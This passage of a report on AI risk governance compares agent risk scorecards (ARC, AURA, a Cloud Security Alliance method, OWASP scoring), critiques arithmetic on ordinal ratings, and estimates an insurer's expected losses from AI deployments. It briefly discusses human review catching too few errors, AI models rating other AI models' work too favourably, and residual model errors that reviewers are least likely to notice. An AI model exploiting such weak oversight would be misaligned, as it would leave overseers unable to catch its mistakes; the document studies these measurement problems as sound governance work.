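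If SR 26-2 does exclude agents, a bank would have to follow the guidance for a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not for a language-model agent that reads the same applicants' bank statements and recommends a refusal. Other laws would still apply to both. Separating them is technically reasonable because tests designed for a fixed formula work poorly on an agent that chooses its own steps. But the applicant's loss is the same, so an internal rating should include the agent.

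### Choosing between points, factors and lists

Points-based scores are the easiest to check afterwards. Anyone can see which answers put the employment insurance model in Level I and dispute any of them. A questionnaire also raises matters that an assessor might forget, such as who collected the data. But the numbers look more precise than they are. The Secretariat says it weights each question by risk, but those weights are still judgements. Another drawback is that departments can see exactly which answers would move them to a different level.

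Factors suit new technology better than fixed scores, because an assessor can give one irreversible action more weight than a dozen reassuring answers. They are most useful to experienced assessors with no stake in the result, because a manager who wants to launch next week can use the same discretion to explain away every concern.

Lists should produce the most agreement, and an organisation can consult one before paying to build a system. They are also hard to manipulate, since a lender cannot plausibly claim that its credit score does something else. But a list gives little information about how much freedom a system has or how many decisions it makes, and it goes out of date when organisations find unforeseen uses.

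An organisation can combine these methods in order of reliability. It can first list the uses that always need a full assessment, such as lending and hiring, and then score those along with any other system that acts without approval. An assessor from outside the team can then raise the score, but not lower it, when an action is irreversible or errors would be hard to notice.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an open-source questionnaire that anyone may reuse outside government, is a good starting point for the scoring step. A company would have to remove questions that apply only to departments, such as whether the project needs new policy authority, and recalculate the maximum scores. It should also add a question about the number of decisions. Finally, it should give "unknown" the highest risk score, so that a team has a reason to find out before launch whether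 it can undo a mistake.

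## Scorecards for AI agents and how they combine ratings

Canada's questionnaire and the EU's list mainly cover decisions about people. An agent that edits software or orders stock can do a lot of damage even if it affects nobody's legal rights, so several groups have published scorecards specifically for agents. These groups ask similar questions about what an agent can reach, how freely it acts and how bad a mistake could be, but they combine the answers differently. One takes the worst score, another averages the scores, and a third multiplies them. The choice of method can move a system from the top of a ranking to the bottom even if its scores stay the same.

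### Twelve scores and a worst-case rule

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC), which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, scores an agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The assessor also picks one of the five user roles described earlier, from operator (L1) to observer (L5). The table includes scores for two of the framework's seven illustrative profiles. Decision support systems advise a person who makes the final decision, while transaction agents handle purchases, payments and claims.

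| Dimension | Scores 1 if | Scores 3 if | Decision support | Transaction agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person must be in the loop for every action | It runs with no real-time oversight | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Its decisions concern one task | They affect the whole enterprise | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Its actions are independent | They form continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
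| Action authority | It only reads or advises | It can execute transactions in full | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | It uses one internal system | It reaches third parties or several domains | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | Harm stays with one user or a small group | Harm spreads across the enterprise or the public | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It has long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo everything | Effects are permanent or cascade | 1 | 1 |
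| Control authority | It works alone | It directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Data is public or harmless | Data is regulated or especially valuable | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | It does not accumulate data | It can draw inferences across sessions | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Its outputs are constrained | Data can leave through many tools or outside routes | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **17** | **15** |
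| **Average** | | | **1.42** | **1.25** |
| **Tier** | | | **3 (high)** | **2 (medium)** |

A system is in Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is L5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every score is 1. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 raises a borderline case from low to medium. Tier 1 calls for documentation and logs, and Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval.

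Decision support reaches Tier 3 only because some of these systems use regulated data, such as medical records. Liu and colleagues intend this result, arguing that low scores should never offset a high one because averaging hides the property that most needs attention.

They also expect critics to call the rule too strict. Their own counterexample is ambient voice technology, which the National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large efficiency gains. They reply that developers who learn early about a high-risk property can build safeguards for it, and that products built without regard to governance will not survive once the rules become binding.

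### Where the worst-case rule goes wrong

The average score never changes a system's tier, so an assessor can skip calculating it. Liu and colleagues say that the average separates low risk from medium, but a system cannot average 1.5 without at least one score of 2 or 3, and a single 2 already puts it in Tier 2.

Tier 1 is also almost impossible to reach. To qualify, a system must use only harmless data, remember nothing, stay within one internal system and involve a person in every action. Of the seven illustrative profiles, four are in Tier 3 and three are in Tier 2, including an assistant that only answers questions from internal documents.

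The transaction profile is scored too low by the framework's own rubric. It gets a 1 for action authority, a score meant for systems that only read or advise, but these agents execute payments. A score of 3 would put them in Tier 3 and raise their total to 17, the same as decision support. Liu and colleagues describe the profiles as illustrative and say medium is arguably the lowest tier for any transaction agent that deals with customers. But they scored decision support with its riskier variants in mind and transaction agents on a mild case, so the published tiers rank decision support above agents that execute payments.

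The shop's refund agent would score 3 for action authority and fall into Tier 3. A staff chatbot that remembers each employee's preferred language would also fall into Tier 3, because it has long-term memory.

The top tier could easily fill up, because a single 3 puts a system in Tier 3. If each of the twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, 72% of systems would be in Tier 3 (1 − 0.9¹²). With four dimensions, the figure would be 34%. Real scores are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that can execute payments often reaches outside systems too. The more the 3s cluster in the same systems, the fewer systems would be in Tier 3.

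The rule also magnifies scoring mistakes. If an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving it one on each dimension, the agent has a 46% chance of being placed in the top tier, and two assessors would disagree about its tier about half the time. If they averaged the scores instead, changing one score from 2 to 3 would move the result by only 0.08.

The defence of the rule is a persuasive argument against averaging, but it does not address the problem of too many systems falling in the top tier. A risk officer who learns that 72 of 100 systems need rigorous controls still has to decide which to examine first. ARC would be more useful if only a few dimensions, such as irreversible effects, could each place a system in the top tier on their own.

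### AURA's weighted average

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe software that scores individual actions. An assessor can use it before launch, or the agent can call it before it acts. A language model can propose the dimensions and scores, and a person can correct them. The total, called gamma, is:

γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

Here, s is the risk, from 0 to 1, on dimension d in context c, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. Each context's share of a dimension is p, and these shares add up to 1. The weight of the dimension is u. Dividing gamma by the sum of the weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

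Suppose the refund agent is about to send money, and the shop gives reversibility a weight of 2 and privacy a weight of 1. Reversibility scores 0.4 because the customer is new and 0.8 because the bank details have just changed. If the two contexts count equally, the overall reversibility score is 0.6. Privacy scores 0.2 in both contexts. Gamma is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2, or 1.4, and the final score is 100 × 1.4 / 3, which rounds to 47.

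Under the sample thresholds in *AURA*, an agent would go ahead if an action's total score is below 30, apply safeguards between 30 and 60, and refer the action to a person above 60. In the paper's example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to an untrusted site to open an account. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. Its total is 58, so the agent pauses, asks which email address to use and verifies the user's identity.

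That result depends heavily on the weights. If the example's five dimensions count equally, doubling the weight of consent raises the score to 62 and sends the form to a person. Adding a sixth dimension that scores 0.1 instead lowers the score to 50. This matters because a language model can add dimensions for each action, and a few irrelevant ones would make a risky action look safer. Under ARC's rule, an extra dimension can raise the tier but not lower it.

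Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address the averaging problem by also calculating the variance of the scores. They advise reviewing the outliers when the total is low but the variance is high. But if nine equally weighted dimensions score 0.1 and one scores 1.0, the total is 19, which is low enough for automatic approval under the sample thresholds. An organisation using AURA should make the variance check override the threshold.

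An organisation should also be careful with AURA's memory. If a user consistently approves sign-ups, the agent can later complete low-risk ones without asking. People often approve requests they have barely read, so a run of approvals is poor evidence that the next sign-up is safe.

### Multiplying four factors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) comes from an industry body that publishes security guidance. Its method asks for the worst that could happen if a system failed or someone misused it, and multiplies four scores:

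risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact radius

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and permissions are what the system can read, change or delegate. The impact radius is the greatest plausible harm from one bad event. Each factor scores from 1 to 3, so the result ranges from 1 to 81.

A tool that suggests marketing content scores 1 on all four factors, so its overall score is 1. The paper's high-risk example, an agent that can change who has access to live systems, scores 3, 2, 3 and 3, which the Cloud Security Alliance reports as 48. The product is 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 can be multiplied to make 48. The Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), published a few weeks before the paper, gives the same wrong figure. The paper also mentions a five-point scale beside a table with three points. An organisation has to settle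 which scale to use before it compares suppliers, because the maximum score is 81 on a three-point scale and 625 on a five-point scale.

The paper also gives no cut-offs for turning a score into a tier, which is a bigger gap. It describes low, medium and high risk in words, with examples. It rates a shop's support chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as medium risk, because the shop can correct the chatbot's mistakes. It also rates a program that screens job applicants as medium risk, but later says the framework flags employment decisions as high risk.

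The Alliance argues for multiplying because a modest restriction can then greatly reduce the score, which gives organisations a reason to add restrictions. If the access agent had to get approval for every change, its autonomy might fall from 2 to 1 and its score from 54 to 27. The risk would not necessarily halve, because the approvers might let most dangerous commands through, as Anthropic's testers did. The assessor should therefore base the autonomy score on the effective level.

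The formula also counts some restrictions twice. The Alliance tells assessors to judge an agent's impact radius given the autonomy and permissions it already has, so narrowing its permissions can lower two of the four factors. The Alliance's most useful advice is to keep the four scores alongside the total, because two suppliers with the same total can have very different weaknesses.

### The same scores under four rules

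The table applies four rules to invented scores for three of the shop's systems. The coding agent has access to the live website, but a developer approves each release and can reverse it quickly. The applicant-scoring program does very little by itself, but a fault in it could affect every applicant.

| System | Criticality | Autonomy | Permissions | Impact | Sum | Average | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
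| Stock-ordering agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 2 | 16 |
| Website coding agent | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2.0 | 3 | 9 |
| Applicant-scoring program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The stock-ordering agent ties for first by sum or average, ranks first by product and ranks last by maximum. The applicant-scoring program ties for first by maximum and ranks last by every other rule. Sums and averages always give the same order when every system has the same number of scores.

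For a given sum, the product is highest when the scores are equal, so multiplying gives a system with one extreme score a lower rating than a system with middling scores throughout. Multiplying makes sense when a zero on one factor makes the others irrelevant, as when a loss of any size has zero probability. A scale that starts at 1 cannot represent this, because an agent with no permissions scores 1, the same as an agent with a few.

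Averaging scores can exempt very risky agents from mandatory controls if the threshold is high. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a weighted average of four scores from 1 to 3, for autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how quickly a system's policy changes. An average of 2.5 triggers mandatory controls. With equal weights, an agent that acts with full autonomy, takes irreversible actions and scores 2 for blast radius would average only 2.25 if its policy never changes.

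Averaging can even cause dangerous capabilities to lower a score. OWASP, a software security organisation, has a method for scoring individual vulnerabilities in agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that an earlier version averaged the standard severity of the flaw with a score for the agent's capabilities, both out of 10. A flaw of severity 8 in an agent with a capability score of 5 came to 6.5 before other adjustments, so the agent's capabilities made the flaw look less serious. OWASP's newer formula starts from the severity and adds part of the difference between it and 10, with more added for higher capability scores. The same flaw then scores 8 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 9.0 after rounding, where 0.5 is the capability score divided by 10 and 0.97 is the default multiplier for a flaw that someone has shown how to exploit.

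### Why arithmetic on ranks can mislead

These scorecards use ordinal scores, which rank levels without measuring how far apart they are. A 3 for impact is worse than a 2, but it could be twice as bad or a hundred times as bad. Adding or multiplying the scores assumes a particular size for these differences.

The rankings by product and sum depend on that assumption. Replacing every 3 in the table with a 5 keeps the levels in the same order, but the coding agent's product rises from 9 to 25, ahead of the stock-ordering agent's 16. By sum, the coding agent now leads the stock-ordering agent by 12 to 8, and the applicant-scoring program ties with the stock-ordering agent. The ranking by maximum stays the same, but using the maximum assumes that a 3 is equally serious on every dimension. ARC's rubric scores both long-term memory and irreversible actions as 3.

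Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined a simpler and much older tool, the risk matrix. This is a grid in which an assessor looks up a hazard's likelihood and severity to find its priority. Cox found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes rate the smaller of two risks higher. Many people nevertheless believe that the ranking reflects the underlying size of the risks (Eight to Late, *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, 2009).

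For example, a matrix might score a yearly likelihood below 10% as 1 and one from 10% to 50% as 2, and score any loss between £10,000 and £100,000 as 2. A fault with a 12% chance of costing £12,000 then scores 2 × 2, or 4, and a fault with a 9% chance of costing £90,000 scores 1 × 2, or 2. The matrix ranks the first fault higher, although its expected loss is £1,440 a year and the second's is £8,100.

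Cox showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a risk matrix can rank them worse than random ordering would. Delegation tends to produce that pattern. For example, the shop lets its agent make thousands of small payments and sends the few large ones to staff, so the most frequent mistakes are usually the cheapest.

The formula for combining scores matters little if bad systems score badly on everything. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports this pattern for "skills", add-ons that give an agent new instructions or abilities. It uses a weighted sum of five scores and finds that moderate changes to the weights barely affect the ranking, because the scores of malicious skills rise together. This is less likely to hold for an organisation's own agents. A sensible organisation allows less autonomy where the consequences are worse, as ExxonMobil did with its field engineers,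 so high scores on one dimension will often accompany low scores on another.

Even for skills, the weights can produce odd ratings. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same formula and labels anything below 4 out of 10 benign. A skill with the worst scores for data sensitivity and irreversibility, and zeros elsewhere, gets 3.3 and is therefore labelled benign. The stated reason for the lower weights is that neither property is a way to attack a system. That is reasonable for detecting malicious add-ons, but an honest agent can delete sensitive records by accident.

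Lack of data is a better excuse for simple scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour matrices when they have few or no figures. An organisation that has just deployed its first agent has little data of its own, though it will soon have logs to draw on.

### Whether anyone has tested the scorecards

The papers on ARC, AURA and the Alliance's method report no trial in which separate assessors scored the same agents, and none compares scores with later harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently and reach different results. AURA's software can check its output against labelled examples, but Satta Chiris and Mishra publish no results from such a check. OWASP's formula cuts a score by up to a third for strong safeguards, a figure that OWASP calls provisional until organisations supply data. *Recursive Governance*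 (2026) scores a credit decision engine, a trade executor and other agents, but for a simulation.

Cox found hardly any rigorous research on whether risk matrices, an older tool, improve decisions. The closest evidence on how well assessors agree with each other comes from studies that scored the safety of AI answers about health.

In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three language models scored 1,200 answers for risk. Their agreement on overall risk was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement on severity was higher, between 0.53 and 0.71, for problems that the rubric tied to specific wording, such as how an answer expresses a dose. It was lower for overconfident claims (0.31) and high-alert medicines (0.19), which take clinical judgement to assess.

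Human experts may do no better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI safety in mental health, and single-rater reliability was below 0.40, the usual limit for "poor", on every factor. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreements were systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Averaging such ratings produces a score that none of the experts would endorse.

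A high match rate between ratings can be misleading when most cases fall in the same category. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an automated judge scored 57 interactions twice under the same settings and gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. For policy compliance, the match rate was slightly lower, at 84%, but kappa was 0.79. Nearly all the interactions probably had the same risk level, so the two sets of scores would often have matched by chance. ARC ratings could have the same problem if most of an organisation's agents were in Tier 3.

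These studies scored answers rather than deployments, and looking up an agent's permissions is easier than judging medical advice. Even so, their results, like those of the autonomy scale trials, support wording each level as something an assessor can observe.

### Combining ratings with less arithmetic

An organisation should start by keeping real quantities as they are. The inventory already records that the shop's agent refuses 24,000 requests a year, and converting that figure to a rating of 3 only discards information. Where the organisation can also estimate error rates and costs, it can calculate its exposure in money.

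For everything else, it can write down which combinations of answers lead to which tier. OWASP is developing decision trees for this purpose and tells users not to average its scores or to read anything into small differences within a severity band. The shop might use this table:

| Worst plausible mistake | A tested control would stop it | No tested control would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, and easy to undo | Low | Low |
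| Serious, but staff would soon notice and could undo it | Low | Medium |
| Serious, and hard to notice or undo | Medium | High |

A tested control is one that has been shown to work, such as a payment limit that the payment system enforces or a reviewer who catches enough planted errors. OWASP similarly assumes that safeguards are weak until an assessor can show otherwise. The applicant-scoring program is high risk under this table because applicants rarely learn why they missed an interview and nobody has tested the recruiters. The refund agent's refusals are also high risk because one misread rule could affect thousands of customers who never complain. The coding agent is low or medium risk, depending on whether the developer's approval has passed a test.

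This grid is still coarse, so two decisions in the same cell may carry very different risks, and the shop should rank them by volume. Its advantage is that a manager who disagrees with a result can point to the cell and dispute it. Cox recommends using matrices only with a careful explanation of the judgements inside them, which is much harder to give for a product of four scores.

Even a correct ranking can be a poor guide to spending. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list may not select the set of measures that reduces risk the most when the benefits of those measures are correlated. Suppose the shop can afford two safeguards, and the top two on its list both protect against a bad update from the same model supplier. Once it has bought the first, the second adds very little, so the shop would do better to buy the third, which stops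 a different kind of failure.

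## Adding the ratings up to an organisation's exposure

A board that has a rating for every deployment must still estimate how much harm they could cause together. The quickest method is to count the systems in the top tier, but the count depends heavily on how the assessor lists the systems and where the tier's threshold is set. Listing one agent as two entries can double the count, and a small change to the threshold can reduce it to zero. The count also ignores how often each system makes decisions and how much harm its mistakes cause.

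An insurer might have four AI deployments. One pays small claims automatically, without review. Another scores applications for cover, and staff approve each score. The third is a coding agent that changes the insurer's software while engineers watch and can step in. The fourth is a document assistant that staff use to find and summarise policies. If the insurer counts the systems that act with nobody able to stop them, it will count only the claims system, which accounts for less than a quarter of its expected loss.

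### The insurer's expected loss

The exposure formula used for the refund agent also works for a whole organisation. The assessor applies it to each type of decision over a year and adds up the results:

expected yearly loss = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × average loss per uncaught error

| Deployment | Human role | Decisions a year | Error rate | Share of errors not caught | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
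|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim payments | Out of the loop | 40,000 | 2% | 100% | €300 | €240,000 |
| Underwriting scores | In the loop | 10,000 | 4% | 70% | €2,000 | €560,000 |
| Coding agent | On the loop | 5,000 | 0.2% | 20% | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| Document assistant | Staff use it as a tool | 200,000 | 3% | 5% | €20 | €6,000 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **€1,106,000** |

Underwriting accounts for half the total loss even though a person approves every score. Staff stop only 30% of the errors, and each one they miss costs nearly seven times as much as a wrong payment. The coding agent has two uncaught errors a year, but they cause 27% of the loss. The document assistant makes 78% of the decisions and causes about 0.5% of the loss.

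The insurer can use the same figures to decide where to spend money. Raising the underwriting catch rate to 90% would reduce that loss from €560,000 to €80,000. This would save €48 per application, which would pay for a lot of extra checking. To save as much by improving the model alone, the insurer would have to cut the model's error rate from 4% to less than 0.6%.

Adding a reviewer to the most autonomous system would achieve much less. A reviewer who stopped 30% of the wrong payments would save €72,000 a year, or €1.80 per payment, which would barely cover the cost of the time it takes to open a file.

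The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. The underwriting model gets 9,600 applications right each year. If stricter reviewers overturned 2% of those, they would create 192 new errors. At €2,000 each, these errors would cost €384,000 and cancel most of the €480,000 saving.

### A formal model of the same estimate

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a very similar formula from probability theory. They write the expected loss from one decision as:

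E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The vertical bar means "given", and the terms are:

- **P(F)** is the probability that the system fails, for example by giving an applicant the wrong score.
- **A** is the automation level, from 0 to 1.
- **P(H | F, A)** is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation.
- **E[S | H]** is the average severity of the harm when there is some.

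The derivation has three steps:

1. Divide the expected loss into cases with harm and cases without: E[Loss] = E[Loss | H] × P(H) + E[Loss | no H] × P(no H). Assume that a decision without harm costs nothing. This leaves E[S | H] × P(H).
2. Divide the probability of harm in the same way: P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | no F, A) × P(no F | A). Assume that harm occurs only when the system fails, so the second part is zero.
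3. Assume that the automation level does not affect how often the system fails, so P(F | A) = P(F). Substituting this into the first step gives the formula.

Srivastava and Sah then assume that a failure does harm if and only if the system or a person acts on the failed output. The middle term, P(H | F, A), is then the probability that a failed output is acted on, which is 1 minus the catch rate, a quantity an organisation can measure. For the insurer's underwriting, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.7 × €2,000, or €56, per decision and €560,000 over 10,000 decisions.

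The model is called Bayesian, although its derivation needs only the ordinary rules of conditional probability. An organisation can later use Bayes' rule to revise its estimate of harm as it records more incidents.

The formula assumes that only failures cause losses, so it would record no loss when a system does harm without failing, for instance by correctly applying an unfair pricing rule. Srivastava and Sah themselves question the assumption that automation does not affect the failure rate. An organisation's most automated systems might fail less often because it tests them more thoroughly, or more often because they handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases.

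Severity may also depend on which errors review catches. Suppose half of the insurer's 400 underwriting errors cost €500 each and the other half €3,500, so the average is €2,000. If staff stop 60% of the €500 errors and none of the €3,500 ones, their catch rate is still 30%, but the remaining errors cost €740,000 instead of the €560,000 expected from the €2,000 average. The assessor therefore has to use the average loss for errors that got past review.

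The automation level, A, is of little use in the calculation. Srivastava and Sah set it to the highest of three scores, which cover who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect a failure. A system that makes the decision itself scores 1 on the first, so the insurer's payment system and its coding agent both have an A of 1. But nobody stops the wrong payments, and engineers stop 80% of the coding agent's errors. Srivastava and Sah do not establish how the level relates to the share of failures that cause harm, and leave that to future research, so an assessor should use a tested catch rate instead.

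Their underwriting example shows how much depends on that figure. A lender decides 1,000 applications a month, 3% of the decisions fail, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures take effect and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If people review approvals above $10,000, 15% take effect and the loss is $225,000. After paying $100,000 for the reviewers, the lender is $950,000 better off.

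Srivastava and Sah describe the example as stylised, and its 85% catch rate is hard to believe. The reviewers would never see wrong refusals, or wrong approvals below $10,000, so they could catch 85% of failures only if nearly all failures were large approvals. With the insurer's catch rate of 30%, review would save $225,000 a month, or $125,000 after costs.

The paper concludes that organisations with highly automated systems should spend relatively more on controls and less on accuracy. This does not follow from the formula alone, because the value of improving one factor depends on the size of the other. Reducing the error rate of the insurer's payments by one percentage point would save €120,000 a year, while raising the catch rate by one point would save €2,400. Controls may still be the better purchase if an organisation with none can stop half of its errors cheaply, so it has to compare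 the prices of the two improvements.

### Losses too large to average

An expected loss of €300,000 a year from the coding agent could come from very different risks. If each uncaught error cost exactly €150,000, the insurer would have five or more of them in about one year in 20. It would lose at least €750,000 in such a year, which would be unpleasant but manageable.

Now suppose that 99 in every 100 uncaught errors cost €50,000 and the other costs €10,050,000. The average is still €150,000. In most years the insurer would lose around €100,000, but about once in 50 years it would lose more than €10 million, which would bankrupt it if it had €8 million in capital.

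Knight Capital, a trading firm, suffered a loss of this kind on 1 August 2012, when new software it had installed reactivated old code by mistake. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff halted the system. Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate their model, but they treat this single loss as an average. They divide it by an estimated maximum loss of $500 million and by a 0.9 probability of harm, and conclude that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failing. One loss is not enough evidence for that figure, and a firm whose releases failed so often would probably have gone out of business before 2012.

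The board should see both the average loss and the loss in a very bad year, and know whether the organisation could survive such a year. Some controls reduce the bad-year loss far more than the average. For example, an automatic halt that limited any one software failure to €1 million would reduce the coding agent's expected loss from €300,000 to €119,000 a year, but its main benefit would be to keep the insurer solvent in a very bad year.

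### Systems that share a model

Adding up averages also hides the risk that systems fail together. The insurer's payment and underwriting systems might both run on the same supplier's language model. If an update made the model worse at reading scanned forms, both error rates could rise by half, to 3% and 6%. Over a full year, the two systems' combined loss would rise from €800,000 to €1,200,000.

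If each model has a 10% chance a year of such an update, the expected extra loss is €40,000 a year whether or not the systems share a model. If the systems used different models and the updates were independent, both would go wrong together in only 1% of years, but with a shared model they would do so in 10% of years, and the organisation would lose the whole €400,000 each time.

Shared models may produce similar mistakes even without a bad update. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods may make AI systems' outputs more alike than those of different people. It also warns that the mistakes that remain after training can be mainly those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. If that happened in underwriting, an update that lowered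 the error rate could also lower the catch rate.

The insurer can find shared models by recording each deployment's supplier and model version in the inventory. It can then rerun old cases on a new version before adopting it, and switch one system at a time. If staff notice the bad update after a month and reverse it, the extra loss is about €33,000 instead of €400,000.

### Harm that a total in euros can hide

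The average loss of €2,000 per underwriting error may cover only the insurer's own costs. An applicant who is wrongly refused cover and never complains costs the insurer almost nothing, but may then have a house fire while uninsured. If the insurer leaves out that harm, its reported exposure could fall when more applicants accept wrong refusals without complaining.

Estimating the applicants' losses in euros helps, but with a single total the insurer could still offset harm to applicants with savings on software failures. It would do better to report how many people it wrongly refuses and set a limit on that number. Srivastava and Sah's severity term can represent money, injuries or lost civil liberties, but they acknowledge that comparing such harms across fields requires a common scale. A single organisation can avoid needing one by giving its board two totals.

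An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. The payment system's 2% error rate could be 1% for nine tenths of customers and 11% for the rest, perhaps those who write their claims in a second language. The expected loss would still be €240,000 if the average cost per error were the same for both groups. The insurer would notice the difference only if it measured each group's error rate.

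### Uncertain inputs

An exact total such as €1,106,000 is misleading if some of the inputs are guesses. The assessor can check how much each input affects the total by changing one at a time and recalculating. The table assumes that the insurer's underwriting catch rate comes from a test with 50 planted errors, which gives the same 19% to 44% range as the shop's test. The other ranges are illustrative.

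| Input | Central value | Range | Total for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, average loss | €150,000 | €50,000 to €450,000 | €906,000 to €1,706,000 |
| Coding agent, error rate | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% | €956,000 to €1,406,000 |
| Coding agent, share not caught | 20% | 10% to 40% | €956,000 to €1,406,000 |
| Underwriting, catch rate | 30% | 19% to 44% | €994,000 to €1,194,000 |
| Payments, error rate | 2% | 1.5% to 2.5% | €1,046,000 to €1,166,000 |
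| Document assistant, average loss | €20 | €10 to €40 | €1,103,000 to €1,112,000 |

The insurer would learn most from better information about what a software failure costs. It could look at past outages, including those that people caused, and ask engineers what would have happened if they had noticed a problem an hour later. More precise figures for the document assistant would make almost no difference.

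Several inputs may be wrong at once. Taking the worst value for all three of the coding agent's inputs gives a loss of €3.6 million, but that combination is unlikely if the inputs vary independently. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty is proportional (twice as high is as likely as half as high), the assessor can combine them:

exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 4.4

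The 2s and the 3 are the factors by which each input could be too high or too low. Dividing and multiplying €300,000 by 4.4 gives a 90% range of roughly €70,000 to €1.3 million. The coding agent could therefore be a bigger problem than underwriting, although its central estimate is much lower.

On the same assumptions, the average of the possible losses is about €450,000, because the estimate can be too low by far more than it can be too high. Multiplying best guesses together therefore tends to understate the expected loss. For a whole organisation, it is easier to have a spreadsheet draw random values from each range several thousand times and add up the results.

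### Anthropic's index of its own delegated work

Few organisations publish any measure of how much work they have delegated to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced one such measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude carries out.

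The levels come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that divided AI R&D into six categories and more than sixty tasks, each of which it rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls this a first attempt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes how Anthropic uses the scale:

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
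| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement | Part of the remaining share, under 10% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 90%, including AL4 |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement | None in any area measured |

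In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, such as Slack messages and other documents. This is a strength because such records show what staff and the model did, whereas most autonomy ratings rely on what a system has permission to do.

The main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that accepted a confident progress report without checking it might rate Claude as leading work that an engineer had directed closely.

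The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters a lot here because so much of the work lies close to it. If the rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the share that Claude leads would rise from 26% to about 32%. Aiken's study found that human raters also struggle to separate levels of autonomy, so Anthropic would need to have people rate a sample independently and to publish how often they agreed with the model.

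The rise since February may be more reliable than the 26% figure, since a rater that consistently scores too high inflates both months' figures. That holds only if the same model rated both months by the same rules.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping researchers rather than working autonomously. This is consistent with the absence of AL5 work, but METR measured the pace of progress, so its estimate does not confirm the 26%.

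### Why a share of delegated work is not exposure

AI's share of an organisation's work can rise without people handing over anything they used to do. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that measuring the fraction of work done by AI ignores how AI changes what work a company does. For example, a laboratory where people lead 100 experiments might let an agent lead 35 more that nobody would otherwise have run. AI would then lead 26% of the experiments, though people would still lead 100.

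Even a perfectly measured share leaves out the error rate, catch rate and cost per error, which make up most of the loss formula. At the insurer, the document assistant makes 78% of decisions but causes very little loss, while the coding agent makes 2% and causes more than a quarter of the total. The 26% at Anthropic could likewise be harmless experiments or changes to the systems that contain its most capable models.

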